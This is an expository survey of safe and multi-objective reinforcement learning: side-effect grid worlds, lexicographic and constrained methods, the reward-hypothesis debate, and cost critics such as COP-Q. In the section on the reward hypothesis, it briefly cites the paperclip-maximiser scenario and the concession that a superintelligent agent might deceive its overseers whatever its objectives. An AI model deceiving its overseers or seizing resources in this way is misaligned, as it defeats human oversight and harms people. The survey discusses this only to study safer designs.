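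The test environments are small grid worlds. In BreakableBottles, the agent must carry two bottles along a corridor. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one at each of the three tiles between the ends, or about 27% per crossing. If it carries them one at a time, it never drops one but takes longer. MO-Gymnasium's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public version of the task, gives separate rewards for elapsed time, bottles delivered and bottles left on the ground. UnbreakableBottles is the same except that the agent can pick up what it drops.

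In Sokoban, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, or take a few more steps and push it somewhere harmless. In Doors, the shortest path takes six moves and leaves doors open. Closing the doors raises that to eight, and a detour that avoids them takes ten.

### Comparing the rules in the grid worlds

Smith and colleagues trained three agents on all four tasks, for 5,000 episodes in each of 100 runs. The agents were SFELLA, Vamplew's thresholded agent and one that added the rewards with equal weights. They then repeated the experiment with either the task reward or the impact reward multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. The table gives the average hidden score during training for some of these settings.

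| Task | Rule | Original | Task reward × 100 | Impact × 0.1 | Impact × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | Plain sum | 1.48 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 6.05 |
| | Thresholded | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.41 | −0.48 |
| | SFELLA | 6.54 | 6.40 | 1.88 | −3.49 |
| UnbreakableBottles | Plain sum | 28.76 | 28.71 | 28.77 | 27.42 |
| | Thresholded | 27.09 | 27.08 | 28.72 | 14.60 |
| | SFELLA | 27.99 | 27.85 | 28.74 | 18.67 |
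| Sokoban | Plain sum | −14.97 | −14.97 | −14.99 | 10.86 |
| | Thresholded | 10.76 | 10.82 | −14.95 | 10.49 |
| | SFELLA | −10.29 | −10.97 | −14.98 | 3.76 |
| Doors | Plain sum | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.52 | 3.95 |
| | Thresholded | 3.87 | 3.85 | −0.63 | 2.82 |
| | SFELLA | 4.38 | 4.17 | 8.29 | 2.73 |

The thresholded agent's scores hardly change when the task reward is 100 times larger, as expected for an agent that never weighs the task against safety. But when the impact reward is ten times smaller, the agent's score in Sokoban falls from 10.76 to −14.95, presumably because a box in the corner now counts as safe enough under the unchanged threshold. To set the threshold, the designer therefore needs to know the scale of the impact reward but not that of the task reward.

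SFELLA's clearest advantage is in BreakableBottles. Smith and colleagues attribute it to faster learning, because SFELLA always gives some weight to the task, while the thresholded agent learns little about the task until its safety estimates pass the threshold. Thresholded agents can even stop moving early in training. For example, an agent holding two bottles may judge every step towards the goal too risky.

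To test this explanation, Smith and colleagues rounded the values before applying SFELLA so that its output would change in steps, like a threshold's. Rounding impact to whole numbers reduced the BreakableBottles score to 4.08. Rounding it to the nearest hundred, which effectively removes it, reduced the score to 1.39, below the thresholded agent's 1.82 in that experiment. These results fit the explanation, though coarse rounding also discards information about safety.

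SFELLA does much worse than the thresholded agent in Sokoban, where a single irreversible push matters. At the original scale, the box in the corner has an impact of −1, which SFELLA turns into −1.72. This penalty was apparently too small to outweigh the time saved. With the impact reward ten times larger, SFELLA scored 10.92.

With impact multiplied by 100, the plain sum scores higher on all four tasks than the thresholded agent does at its original settings, and it comes close to SFELLA's original scores on the three tasks where SFELLA does well. The hidden score is itself a weighted combination, in which one unit of impact is worth 10 to 50 units of task reward, so a large enough weight on impact is bound to do well. These experiments show that equal weights are a poor choice and that each rule depends on scale differently, but not that a non-linear rule is necessary, since none of the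 tasks is built like A, B and C.

### Transforming rewards or values

In those experiments, SFELLA transformed the critic's value estimates when the agent chose an action. Smith and colleagues also tried transforming each reward as it arrived. With that change, SFELLA lost its advantage in BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded agent in Doors.

They argue that the two versions agree in the long run and differ only in how fast the agent learns. That is true when an action always leads to the same single reward, but not when outcomes vary. For example, a 10% chance of losing 5 has an average of −0.5, which SFELLA turns into −0.65. Transforming the loss of 5 first gives −147, and 10% of that is −14.7. In a discussion of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important in AI Safety Research* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, 2021), a commenter similarly says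 that transforming rewards makes the agent more averse to risk, because the exponential magnifies bad outcomes before they are averaged over time, but also slows learning.

Transforming the rewards therefore protects better against rare disasters, but the transformation applies to each step's reward separately, not to the episode's total. A hundred small losses in one episode count the same as one small loss in each of a hundred episodes.

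### Building the priority into the environment

Another approach combines the two objectives into one reward, with a weight on safety large enough to reproduce the strict ordering. For the delivery robot, any weight above 21.05 is large enough, or above 600 if the robot can refuse trips. Such a weight always exists in a problem with finitely many states and actions, but someone has to find it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2021) presents an algorithm that redesigns the environment, with a formal guarantee that the agent learns to behave ethically while pursuing its own goal.

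These methods are expensive because they have to find the best policies for many different weights. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Safety embedding*, report that the search for the weight took about 86% of the computation in an earlier approximate method. Their alternative needs only one training run to find it:

1. Train an agent with lexicographic PPO, which keeps separate losses for safety and the task and adjusts the weight on safety during training.
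2. Record the weight w at the end of training.
3. Build a new environment with the reward r_task + w × r_safety, in which any ordinary algorithm can train.

Lexicographic PPO works much like a Lagrangian method, but without a fixed cost limit. The weight on safety rises when the agent's current safety loss exceeds its recent average by more than a tolerance, and falls otherwise. The tolerance shrinks to zero over training, so the agent can explore at first but later has to preserve the safety it has achieved.

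Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested the method in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where a car had to pass obstacles and reach the end of a road. The task reward was for speed, progress and arrival. The safety reward was for staying centred and in the right-hand lane, and it included penalties for driving below 20 km/h and for crashing or leaving the road, the latter set at 2,000. Over three runs, the weight settled at about 5.7. The lexicographic agents finished 98.7% of episodes without a crash and reached the goal equally often.

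They then trained ordinary PPO on the combined reward. The new agents never crashed, but they never reached the goal either, because they drove at less than 8 km/h and ran out of time. On average, the lexicographic agents earned more task reward and more than twice as much safety reward per episode. The slow policy therefore did not maximize even the combined reward. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues likewise conclude that training had settled on a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve. They plan to increase the penalty for driving slowly.

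The combined reward did produce useful driving on a different, more complex road, where the agents reached the goal in 98% of episodes but ignored the right-hand lane. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues consider the environment safe because crashes were rare throughout. Cars that never reached the goal are weak support for that conclusion, and the evidence is preliminary because it comes from three runs in a simulator without randomness. The experiment also shows that a weight that worked at the end of one training process may not work when fixed from the beginning. The lexicographic agents had learned to drive while the weight was still lower.

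### Several task objectives under a limit

Limits and multiple objectives can be combined. If there are several task rewards, the designer can maximise a utility function of them subject to a limit on cost:

maximise u( J₁(π), …, J_m(π) ) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Suppose the delivery robot's fast route uses 8 units of battery per trip and the slow route uses 3, and the limit is 0.05 collisions per trip. If a unit of battery is worth 0.5 points, the fast route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 points and the slow one 6 − 1.5 = 4.5, so the robot takes the fast route as often as the limit allows, on 21% of trips. If a unit is worth 1 point, the fast route is worth 2 points and the slow one 3, so the robot always takes the slow route. The firm can change the value of a unit of battery in the utility function without raising the collision rate above the limit.

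If u is a weighted sum, each choice of weights gives an ordinary CMDP, which any of the methods for enforcing limits can solve. Solving the CMDP for many choices of weights gives a set of trade-offs between speed and battery use, all within the same collision limit. As with A, B and C, the set may omit some compromises if the robot is not allowed to mix policies.

The discussion of *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important in AI Safety Research* includes a proposal to group objectives in a similar way, with safety objectives in one set and task objectives in another. A concave utility function would allow trade-offs within each set, and a lexicographic ordering would put the safety set first. Two levels are manageable, but a strict ordering of dozens of objectives would give those near the bottom almost no influence.

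The designer still has to decide which objectives belong in the protected set and in what order. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), an autonomous vehicle learns to respect safety, comfort and achievement (its own driving goal). The vehicle's behaviour changes with the order of these values, so a guarantee that it follows the chosen order does not ensure good behaviour if the order is badly chosen.

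## Whether a single reward could do the same work

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues designed the combined reward for their driving agents to the keep the priority of safety within a single number. Some researchers think a single number is always enough. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed this in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives. If he is right, cost limits and separate objectives may be convenient but are never necessary.

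*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* distinguishes two readings of the reward hypothesis. The first is that a single reward function suffices for any problem, which constrained MDPs appear to contradict. The second is advice to researchers to concentrate on single-objective problems because the field will progress fastest that way.

*Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) makes the stronger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote its example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. Silver and his co-authors accept that an agent can have several objectives, but they hold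 that one reward can represent weighted combinations of them. In a companion post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton put it more bluntly after a talk in 2015, telling them that there is no such thing as a multi-objective problem.

### The reply and the objections to it

The reply by Vamplew and colleagues rests on three premises. The first is that some goals cannot be written as a single number. A weighted sum never selects a compromise like policy C, and no numerical score reproduces a strict ordering that puts safety first. Such a score would need a separate interval of the number line for each possible level of safety, with room in each for all the task rewards, and the line cannot hold that many intervals.

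However, a designer can combine objectives in ways other than a weighted sum. A program outside the agent can total each objective over an episode, apply any function to the totals and give the agent the result as a single reward at the end. This would select C. Vamplew and colleagues accept that this is possible but point out that the agent then receives zero reward at every step except the last, which gives it little to learn from. A strict ordering of objectives is also less of a problem in practice than in theory, because a large enough weight on safety reproduces it in any finite problem.

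The second premise is that a single reward fixes the trade-off before training. An agent that receives only r − 30c cannot determine how much of a low reward came from collisions. If the firm later decides that a collision is twice as bad, the agent has to learn again from new rewards. An agent that receives both numbers can learn policies for many trade-offs and switch between those policies immediately. Vamplew and colleagues therefore propose a cycle in which the agent learns a set of policies and follows one, then its overseers review the outcome and adjust the utility function. They add that the engineers who write the reward are seldom ethicists or lawyers, and may not be the people who should decide the trade-off.

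This flexibility requires extra computation, which grows with the number of objectives. Single-reward agents can also have some of this flexibility. An agent that has learned a model of its environment keeps the model when the reward changes, and a policy that takes the weight as an input, like the one Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained, can respond to a new weight immediately. But training such a policy requires separate records of reward and cost, so using it to defend a single reward means accepting much of what Vamplew and colleagues want.

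Their remaining premise is that a single reward is riskier when the agent is powerful. They compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and consumes every available resource. Additional rewards for safety, legality and ethics would make such behaviour less likely.

An agent with several objectives usually still maximises one number, because its utility function combines them before it acts. Extra objectives protect only against the harms that someone thought to include, and a powerful agent could exploit a mistake in the safety reward as well as one in the task reward. Vamplew and his co-authors concede that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers whatever its objectives. Their better argument is that separate estimates for each objective let an overseer see what the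 agent gave up and what it gained in return.

Vamplew and his co-authors also appeal to biology, since animals have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain. This evidence supports both sides, because evolution selects only for reproduction and yet produced those drives, much as Silver and his co-authors would predict. Vamplew and his co-authors answer that designing several objectives is more practical than waiting for an agent to develop them.

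### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can represent. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, the sequences of observations and actions that an agent might experience, and of gambles over histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step can reproduce the ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

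- **Completeness:** any two gambles can be compared, though they may tie.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in place of A.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
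- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They already guarantee a utility for each history, and the reward for a step could be the increase in utility it brings. But computing that increase might require remembering the whole history, and the fifth axiom removes this need.

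A cost limit violates Independence and Continuity. Bowling and colleagues show this in a small environment with four possible histories, and the delivery robot is another example. Under a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the slow route is better than the fast one, which breaks the limit. Independence then implies that replacing a fifth of the slow trips with fast ones is worse than taking only the slow route. But that mix stays within the limit and earns 6.8 instead of 6, so it is better.

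The best mix, which has exactly 0.05 collisions per trip, ranks above the slow route, which ranks above the fast route. Continuity therefore requires some gamble between the best mix and the fast route to be exactly as good as the slow route. No such gamble exists, because adding any chance of the fast route to the best mix, however small, breaks the limit and makes the gamble worse than the slow route.

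Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) argue in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that giving safety strict priority violates only the Continuity axiom. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe gamble. If the other axioms hold, gambles can be ranked by two numbers, the probability of staying safe and, to break ties, the expected reward given safety. Under mild conditions, some deterministic policy is then best from every starting state, as in an ordinary decision process. CMDPs lack this property, which the paper attributes to their violation of the Independence axiom. The need to randomise and the dependence on the starting state therefore come from placing limits on averages, not from keeping safety separate in general.

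The theorem settles the hypothesis only if real goals satisfy the axioms. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) regards the hypothesis as settled on its own terms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, still list it among the field's dogmas and recommend a more nuanced approach, although Abel was one of Bowling's co-authors.

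### Tasks that no Markovian reward expresses

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when such a reward can rank all policies in the order the designer wants. Making one chosen deterministic policy optimal is easy, for example by giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes that policy's action and 0 otherwise. They require the full ranking because training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

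Their first theorem is that a multi-objective ranking meets this standard only if it is equivalent to a weighted sum of the expected returns. This excludes maximin, strict priorities and cost limits, apart from trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. In the delivery robot example, policies rank higher as their share of fast trips rises to 21%, and any policy above 21% ranks at the bottom. If each route has a fixed reward, the expected return is linear in the share of fast trips, so it cannot peak at 21%.

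The second theorem concerns risk aversion. Someone might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the return. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Therefore, no Markovian reward can have a return equal to the logarithm of another's.

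A designer can get around this result in two ways. One who knows the environment in detail can sometimes construct a suitable reward, because only some trajectories can occur there. Bowling and colleagues also note that adding information about the past to the state can solve the problem, as Sauté RL does with the remaining budget. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, which is true in these cases but not in general.

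Skalse and Abate's third class, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising every state with no way back. But no single reward can express a modal task in all environments, unless the modal condition makes no real difference. In this example, the states to penalise differ between environments, much as a delivery firm's list of dead ends would differ between towns.

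These theorems are not by themselves a reason to prefer another way of writing objectives. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of writing objectives by the same standard in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that none can both express nearly everything and be optimised easily with current techniques.

### A reward that changes during training

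*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies goals that are convex functions of the occupancy measure, including those of CMDPs, imitating an expert and exploring evenly. It proves that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies.

A single reward can fail to replace a constraint because it leaves the agent indifferent between policies, as happens at the optimal Lagrange multiplier. If an agent should divide its time equally between two rooms, a fixed reward either makes staying in one room optimal or makes every division of time equally good.

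A changing reward can solve the problem. One algorithm trains the policy on the current reward, while another updates the reward based on the agent's behaviour so far. In the two-room example, the reward for being in a room can be minus the logarithm of the share of time the agent has already spent there. After the agent has spent 90% of its time in the first room and 10% in the second, the reward is 0.11 in the first and 2.30 in the second, so the agent moves to the second. The average of the policies approaches the solution, and with suitable algorithms the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K.

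Zahavy and colleagues show that Lagrangian methods for CMDPs are an instance of this scheme. In a one-state simulation in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the policy settled on the right mix only when the weight adapted faster than the policy. Most published methods that update the two at different speeds adapt the policy faster.

The result supports using reward maximisation for training, since any good algorithm for ordinary rewards will work. It gives less support to the idea of building safety into a fixed reward. The agent receives a single number at each step, but the reward must be recomputed each round using a separate record of visits or costs.

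### Existence, discovery and change of environment

The two sides often misunderstand each other because they treat three questions as one: whether a suitable reward exists, whether a designer can find it, and whether it still works when the environment changes.

Defenders of a single reward are right that one exists that makes a given deterministic policy optimal in a known environment. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that a simpler scalar reward may suffice for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed. But a single reward cannot rank every policy as a cost limit does, or make a particular randomized policy the only optimal one.

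Even when a suitable reward exists, finding it can be hard. Vamplew and colleagues remark that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" does not help anyone build a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour. In their work on side effects, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley found that for some problems a safe policy took much more tuning with a single objective than with several. Separate objectives need tuning too, since the thresholded agent failed in Sokoban when the scale of the impact reward changed. They are easier to specify only if the designer has a better idea of how much harm is acceptable than of how large the penalty for it should be.

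A penalty chosen for one environment may not produce safe behavior in another. Suppose the delivery firm sets a penalty of 30 per collision, so that the robot takes the slow route, and then expands to a second town. The rewards are the same there, but the fast route has only 0.1 collisions per trip. It now scores 10 − 3 = 7 against 5.7 for the slow route, so a robot trained in the second town takes it. The robot's collision rate is then ten times higher than in the first town, even though the second town's streets are safer. If 30 reflects the true harm of a collision, this is the correct response. If the firm chose 30 only because it produced safe driving in the first town, the penalty no longer produces the behavior the firm wanted. A limit of 0.05 collisions per trip would still express what the firm wanted, though the robot would need further training to meet it.

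### The case for an exchange rate

The strongest argument for a single reward is that anyone who chooses coherently already trades safety against reward at some rate. Skalse and Abate compare their first theorem to a 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if a group and each of its members maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the members are the task and safety, the weights give the rate at which one is traded for the other.

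Refusing to set an exchange rate between collisions and reward can be wasteful. With a limit of 0.05 in both towns, raising the limit slightly gains 21 points of reward per extra collision in the first town and 4/0.09, or about 44, in the second. If the firm lowered the first town's limit by 0.01 and raised the second's by 0.006, it would lose 0.21 points per trip in the first town and gain 0.27 in the second. With equal numbers of trips in each town, it would have fewer collisions and more reward overall. Training with a single penalty per collision would find such improvements automatically, whereas two fixed limits rule them out.

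Someone could resist the argument for a single reward by rejecting Continuity and refusing to trade safety for anything. But a robot that followed this rule and could refuse trips would never leave the depot, and most people accept a small risk of an accident when they drive to the shops. Shakerinava et al. acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Someone could also reply that fairness matters as well as the total number of collisions, since residents of the second town may object to bearing more collisions so that the first can have fewer.

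Someone who accepts that there is a correct rate may still use a limit, because nobody knows the rate exactly. Suppose the correct penalty for a collision in the first town is either 15 or 30 points. If the firm guesses 15 and the truth is 30, the robot takes the fast route and loses 1.7 points per trip compared with the best choice. If it guesses 30 and the truth is 15, the robot takes the slow route and loses 1.15. With a limit of 0.05, the robot loses 0.36 if the truth is 30 and 0.91 if it is 15, so its largest possible loss is smaller than under either guess. A defender of the single reward could reply that if both penalties are equally likely, the firm should use their average, 22.5, and take the slow route. On average, that earns only 0.06 points more per trip than the limit does.

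## Separate critics for task and safety

Whether a designer limits cost or penalizes it, the agent has to predict how much cost each action will lead to. It can train one critic on the combined reward r − λc, but it usually trains two, one for reward and one for cost.

### Two predictions and one policy

Each critic has its own Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate result plus the discounted value of what follows:

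Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ_r E[ Q_r(s′, a′) ]

Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ_c E[ Q_c(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy takes there. Training shifts the policy towards actions with a higher value of

Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a)

*SGPC* (2026) gives this as the standard policy update for Lagrangian methods, and PPO-Lagrangian uses a similar update with advantages. Some methods for training language models need no critic because they compare several sampled answers to the same prompt.

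### Problems with a single critic

A single critic has to relearn its predictions whenever λ changes, which is why Stooke and colleagues trained two, one for reward and one for collisions. For the delivery robot's fast route, with a reward of 10 and 0.2 expected collisions, a single critic should predict 6 at λ = 20 and 4 at λ = 30. After λ rises, it keeps predicting 6 until training corrects it, and in a long task the correction has to propagate back from the collision one step at a time. Separate critics predict the 10 and the 0.2, which can be combined immediately with the new λ to give 10 − 30 × 0.2 = 4. They still have to relearn when the policy changes, but not when only λ changes.

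In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) accept this argument but object that two critics duplicate work, since both learn how the environment behaves. They propose that the critics share successor features, which predict what follows each action.

Reward and cost may also need different discount factors. A discount factor below 1 keeps reward learning stable, but a safety budget often limits the undiscounted total cost of an episode. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for teams of agents, sets the cost discount factor to 1, so its cost critic predicts the total cost remaining in the episode. When the two discount factors differ, Q_r − λQ_c is not the value of any single reward signal, so one ordinary critic cannot learn it.

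The most important reason to separate the critics is that their dangerous errors run in opposite directions: overestimated reward and underestimated cost. Every estimate is noisy, and training favours actions that look good, often because of one of these errors. Suppose two actions each have a true expected cost of 0.1, with independent estimates that are equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.075, so an agent that picks that action underestimates its cost by a quarter on average. The Bellman update then passes the error on to earlier states.

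Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that SAC-Lagrangian, which reuses old data, severely underestimated cost in this way and complied poorly with the limit. They add that a cost critic must be more accurate than a reward critic. A reward critic is useful as long as it ranks actions correctly, but the update for λ compares predicted cost with a fixed number. If the limit is 0.05, the true cost is 0.052 and the estimate is 0.048, λ falls when it should rise. Measuring cost from fresh episodes, as PPO-Lagrangian does, avoids this problem but uses far more data.

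With two critics, the designer can bias the reward estimate downward and the cost estimate upward. COX-Q, the algorithm Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) present in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, does this with critics that each predict a range of possible totals. It discards the highest predictions for reward and the lowest for cost.

### Predicting the probability of failure

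With a cost of 1 for a failure that ends the episode, and no discounting, the cost critic predicts the probability of failure, and its Bellman equation becomes

P(s, a) = E[ f(s′) + (1 − f(s′)) P(s′, a′) ]

where f(s′) is 1 if the next state is a failure and 0 otherwise. A probability is easier to set a threshold for than a discounted sum of costs, and the agent can use it to reject single actions. SQRL, a method for carrying safety over to new tasks, relies on a critic of this type.

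*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains such a critic to overestimate the probability of failure and uses it to constrain both the agent's actions and its policy updates. The paper proves that, with high probability, the probability of failure stays bounded throughout training. Some failures still occurred in its experiments with the threshold set to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training, when it had seen few failures.

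### Distributional critics and rare disasters

An ordinary cost critic predicts only the average future cost, so it cannot estimate CVaR. A distributional critic predicts quantiles of the future cost, such as the value that the cost exceeds 10% of the time. The average of the highest quantiles estimates CVaR and replaces Q_c in the policy update. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) is the best-known method of this type.

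A quantile critic can miss rare accidents if it has too few quantiles. With 16 evenly spaced quantiles, the highest is at about the 97th percentile. The robot that had an accident with a cost of 180 on one day in 200 would have a cost of zero at all 16. An exact quantile critic would therefore make the robot look harmless, whereas an ordinary critic would at least output the average cost of 0.9.

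Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested whether distributional critics control the cost of the worst episodes in practice. They first measured five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. On one task, CPO met the limit with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

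They then trained a 32-quantile critic on two of these tasks and kept increasing the penalty on predicted tail cost. Return fell to nearly zero, but tail cost stayed far above the limit. Three other approaches, including one modelled on Sauté RL, failed in the same way on the first task. A related method with an ensemble of quantile critics controlled tail cost on every run in three of four locomotion tasks, where the robot must stay under a speed limit, but did so in none of four navigation tasks.

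The distributional critic may not explain the locomotion results. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the tail estimate with a plain average on two tasks, and the agents were still safe on every run. Their explanation is that tail control requires a policy that often produces episodes that are both safe and rewarding. The robot met the limit in every test episode on one locomotion task, but in only 7% of episodes on a navigation task. They concede that the type of task and the pattern of costs are confounded in their data.

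An earlier result is more favourable to WCSAC. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) used an easier version of one navigation task, with shorter episodes and a cost limit of 10. Over the half of episodes with the highest costs, the average cost was 25.4 with SAC-Lagrangian and 8.7 with WCSAC, which earned only 4% less reward. These agents trained for five times as many steps as Tetteh and Fleming's, and averaging over the worst half of episodes is a much milder test than averaging over the worst tenth.

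### Pessimistic ensembles

An ensemble is a set of critics that start from different random weights. Where data are plentiful they tend to agree, so their disagreement is a rough measure of ignorance. Wu and colleagues replace the predicted cost with

mean + k × standard deviation

across the ensemble. If three critics predict costs of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation 0.016. With k = 2 the agent acts on 0.073, so an action that looked acceptable under a limit of 0.05 no longer does.

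Their tests support a moderate k. With k = 0, violations rose significantly, and on two navigation tasks the agent never learned to meet the limit. A very large k reduced reward. They also tested their full method, CAL, on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the constraint was each advertiser's target return on investment. In the last two of four weeks, CAL's violation rates were 18.2% and 17.3%, compared with at least 20.9% and 19.5% for four other methods, and advertisers' payments were more than twice as high. The reduction in violations is modest, but few methods in this field have been tested on a live platform.

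An ensemble can also screen actions after training. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest cost that any critic predicts, so one critic's underestimate alone won't let a dangerous action through.

### COP-Q and correlated errors

Most pessimistic methods treat uncertainty about reward and uncertainty about safety as unrelated. In *COP-Q*, Li, Zanger and colleagues (2026) argue that this loses information, because a critic that overestimates reward often underestimates safety.

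Suppose two critics score an action on safety and reward, with higher scores better on both. One predicts (8, 13) and the other (12, 8), so the totals are 21 and 20. Independent handling takes the lower score on each objective, which gives (8, 8). The total of 16 is well below either critic's total, so the agent undervalues the action and learns slowly. Scalarised handling takes both scores from the critic with the lower total, which gives (12, 8). This total is conservative, but the safety score is the more optimistic of the two.

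COP-Q, short for Cholesky-Ordered Projection Q-learning, trains three critics that each predict both values. It computes the means μ_c and μ_r, the standard deviations σ_c and σ_r, and the correlation ρ between the safety and reward predictions. Its cautious estimates are

safety: μ_c − β u_c σ_c

reward: μ_r − β σ_r ( ρ u_c + √(1 − ρ²) u_r )

where u_c and u_r are the weights on the two objectives, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and β sets the overall degree of caution. The algorithm uses these estimates both as training targets for the critics and to update the policy.

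The formula puts safety first because its safety estimate depends only on uncertainty about safety, so nothing about reward can weaken it. Only the reward estimate depends on the correlation. With equal weights, the formula treats both objectives the same when there is no correlation. At ρ = −0.41, the deduction from reward is half as large, while the deduction from safety is unchanged. Below about −0.71, the formula would raise the reward estimate above its mean, though none of the average correlations that Li, Zanger and colleagues measured was close to that.

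When safety is a cost with a multiplier λ, the weights before scaling are −λ for cost and 1 for task reward. The minus sign turns the deduction into an addition to predicted cost. This addition shrinks to zero with λ, so the formula does not protect against underestimated cost when λ is zero.

In the main test, four simulated robots had to move forward, and a fall ended the episode. The table gives the average number of falls in 1,000 test episodes. The "lower of each" method uses critics that predict both values jointly, but still takes the lower value for each objective.

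| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent critics | 16 | 19 | 22 | 912 |
| Lower of each | 19 | 88 | 21 | 970 |
| Lower total | 253 | 62 | 31 | 968 |
| COP-Q | 7 | 13 | 23 | 31 |

COP-Q gained most on the humanoid, where the correlation was −0.41, and nothing on the ant, where it was −0.05, which fits the theory. However, a humanoid that falls in over 90% of episodes has barely learned to walk, so that column reflects speed of learning as much as caution.

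The "safety" signal in this test also included forward speed, which left only energy use for the reward. Li, Zanger and colleagues chose this because a signal that covers only staying upright is nearly constant, so the critics' predictions barely differ and the correlation becomes unreliable. When they used that signal, COP-Q was no safer than independent critics, and training was unstable for the hopper and the humanoid. The large gains therefore come from a setting where the safety signal already included most of the task.

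The navigation results are better evidence for the method, because cost in those tasks comes only from contact with hazards and similar events. CAL and another pessimistic method incurred almost no cost but earned little reward. COP-Q kept costs at or near the limit of 10 per episode and earned substantially more reward.

### A short-horizon critic with an action filter

A legged robot often falls several steps after the mistake that caused the fall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train a critic to predict whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. The horizon is "receding" because it moves forward with each step.

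This critic is mainly a classifier and does not rely on a Bellman equation. After each run, the algorithm labels a step unsafe if a fall occurred within the next H steps, and safe otherwise. Unsafe labels get less weight the further away the fall is, since a distant fall may have had another cause. Training also penalizes safety scores that drop too quickly between safe steps, much like the barrier functions that some filters use. The final estimate comes from an ensemble and leans towards its most pessimistic members.

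The filter then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that keeps the predicted score from falling too fast. Close to the proposed action u₀, it approximates this requirement as a · u ≥ b, where a is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The corrected action is

u = u₀ + a × max(0, b − a · u₀) / ( ‖a‖² + σ²/κ )

where σ is the ensemble's disagreement and κ is a constant. Because this is a formula, the robot does not have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, and training can pass gradients through the filter. The policy also pays a penalty for differing from the filtered action, so it learns to need fewer corrections.

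For a given shortfall, greater disagreement makes the correction smaller. This avoids large corrections based on doubtful predictions, but it also weakens the filter where the critic is least reliable. The pessimistic safety estimate has the opposite effect because it falls as disagreement rises. In Ju and colleagues' example run, the estimate dropped sharply when disagreement peaked, and most corrections happened then.

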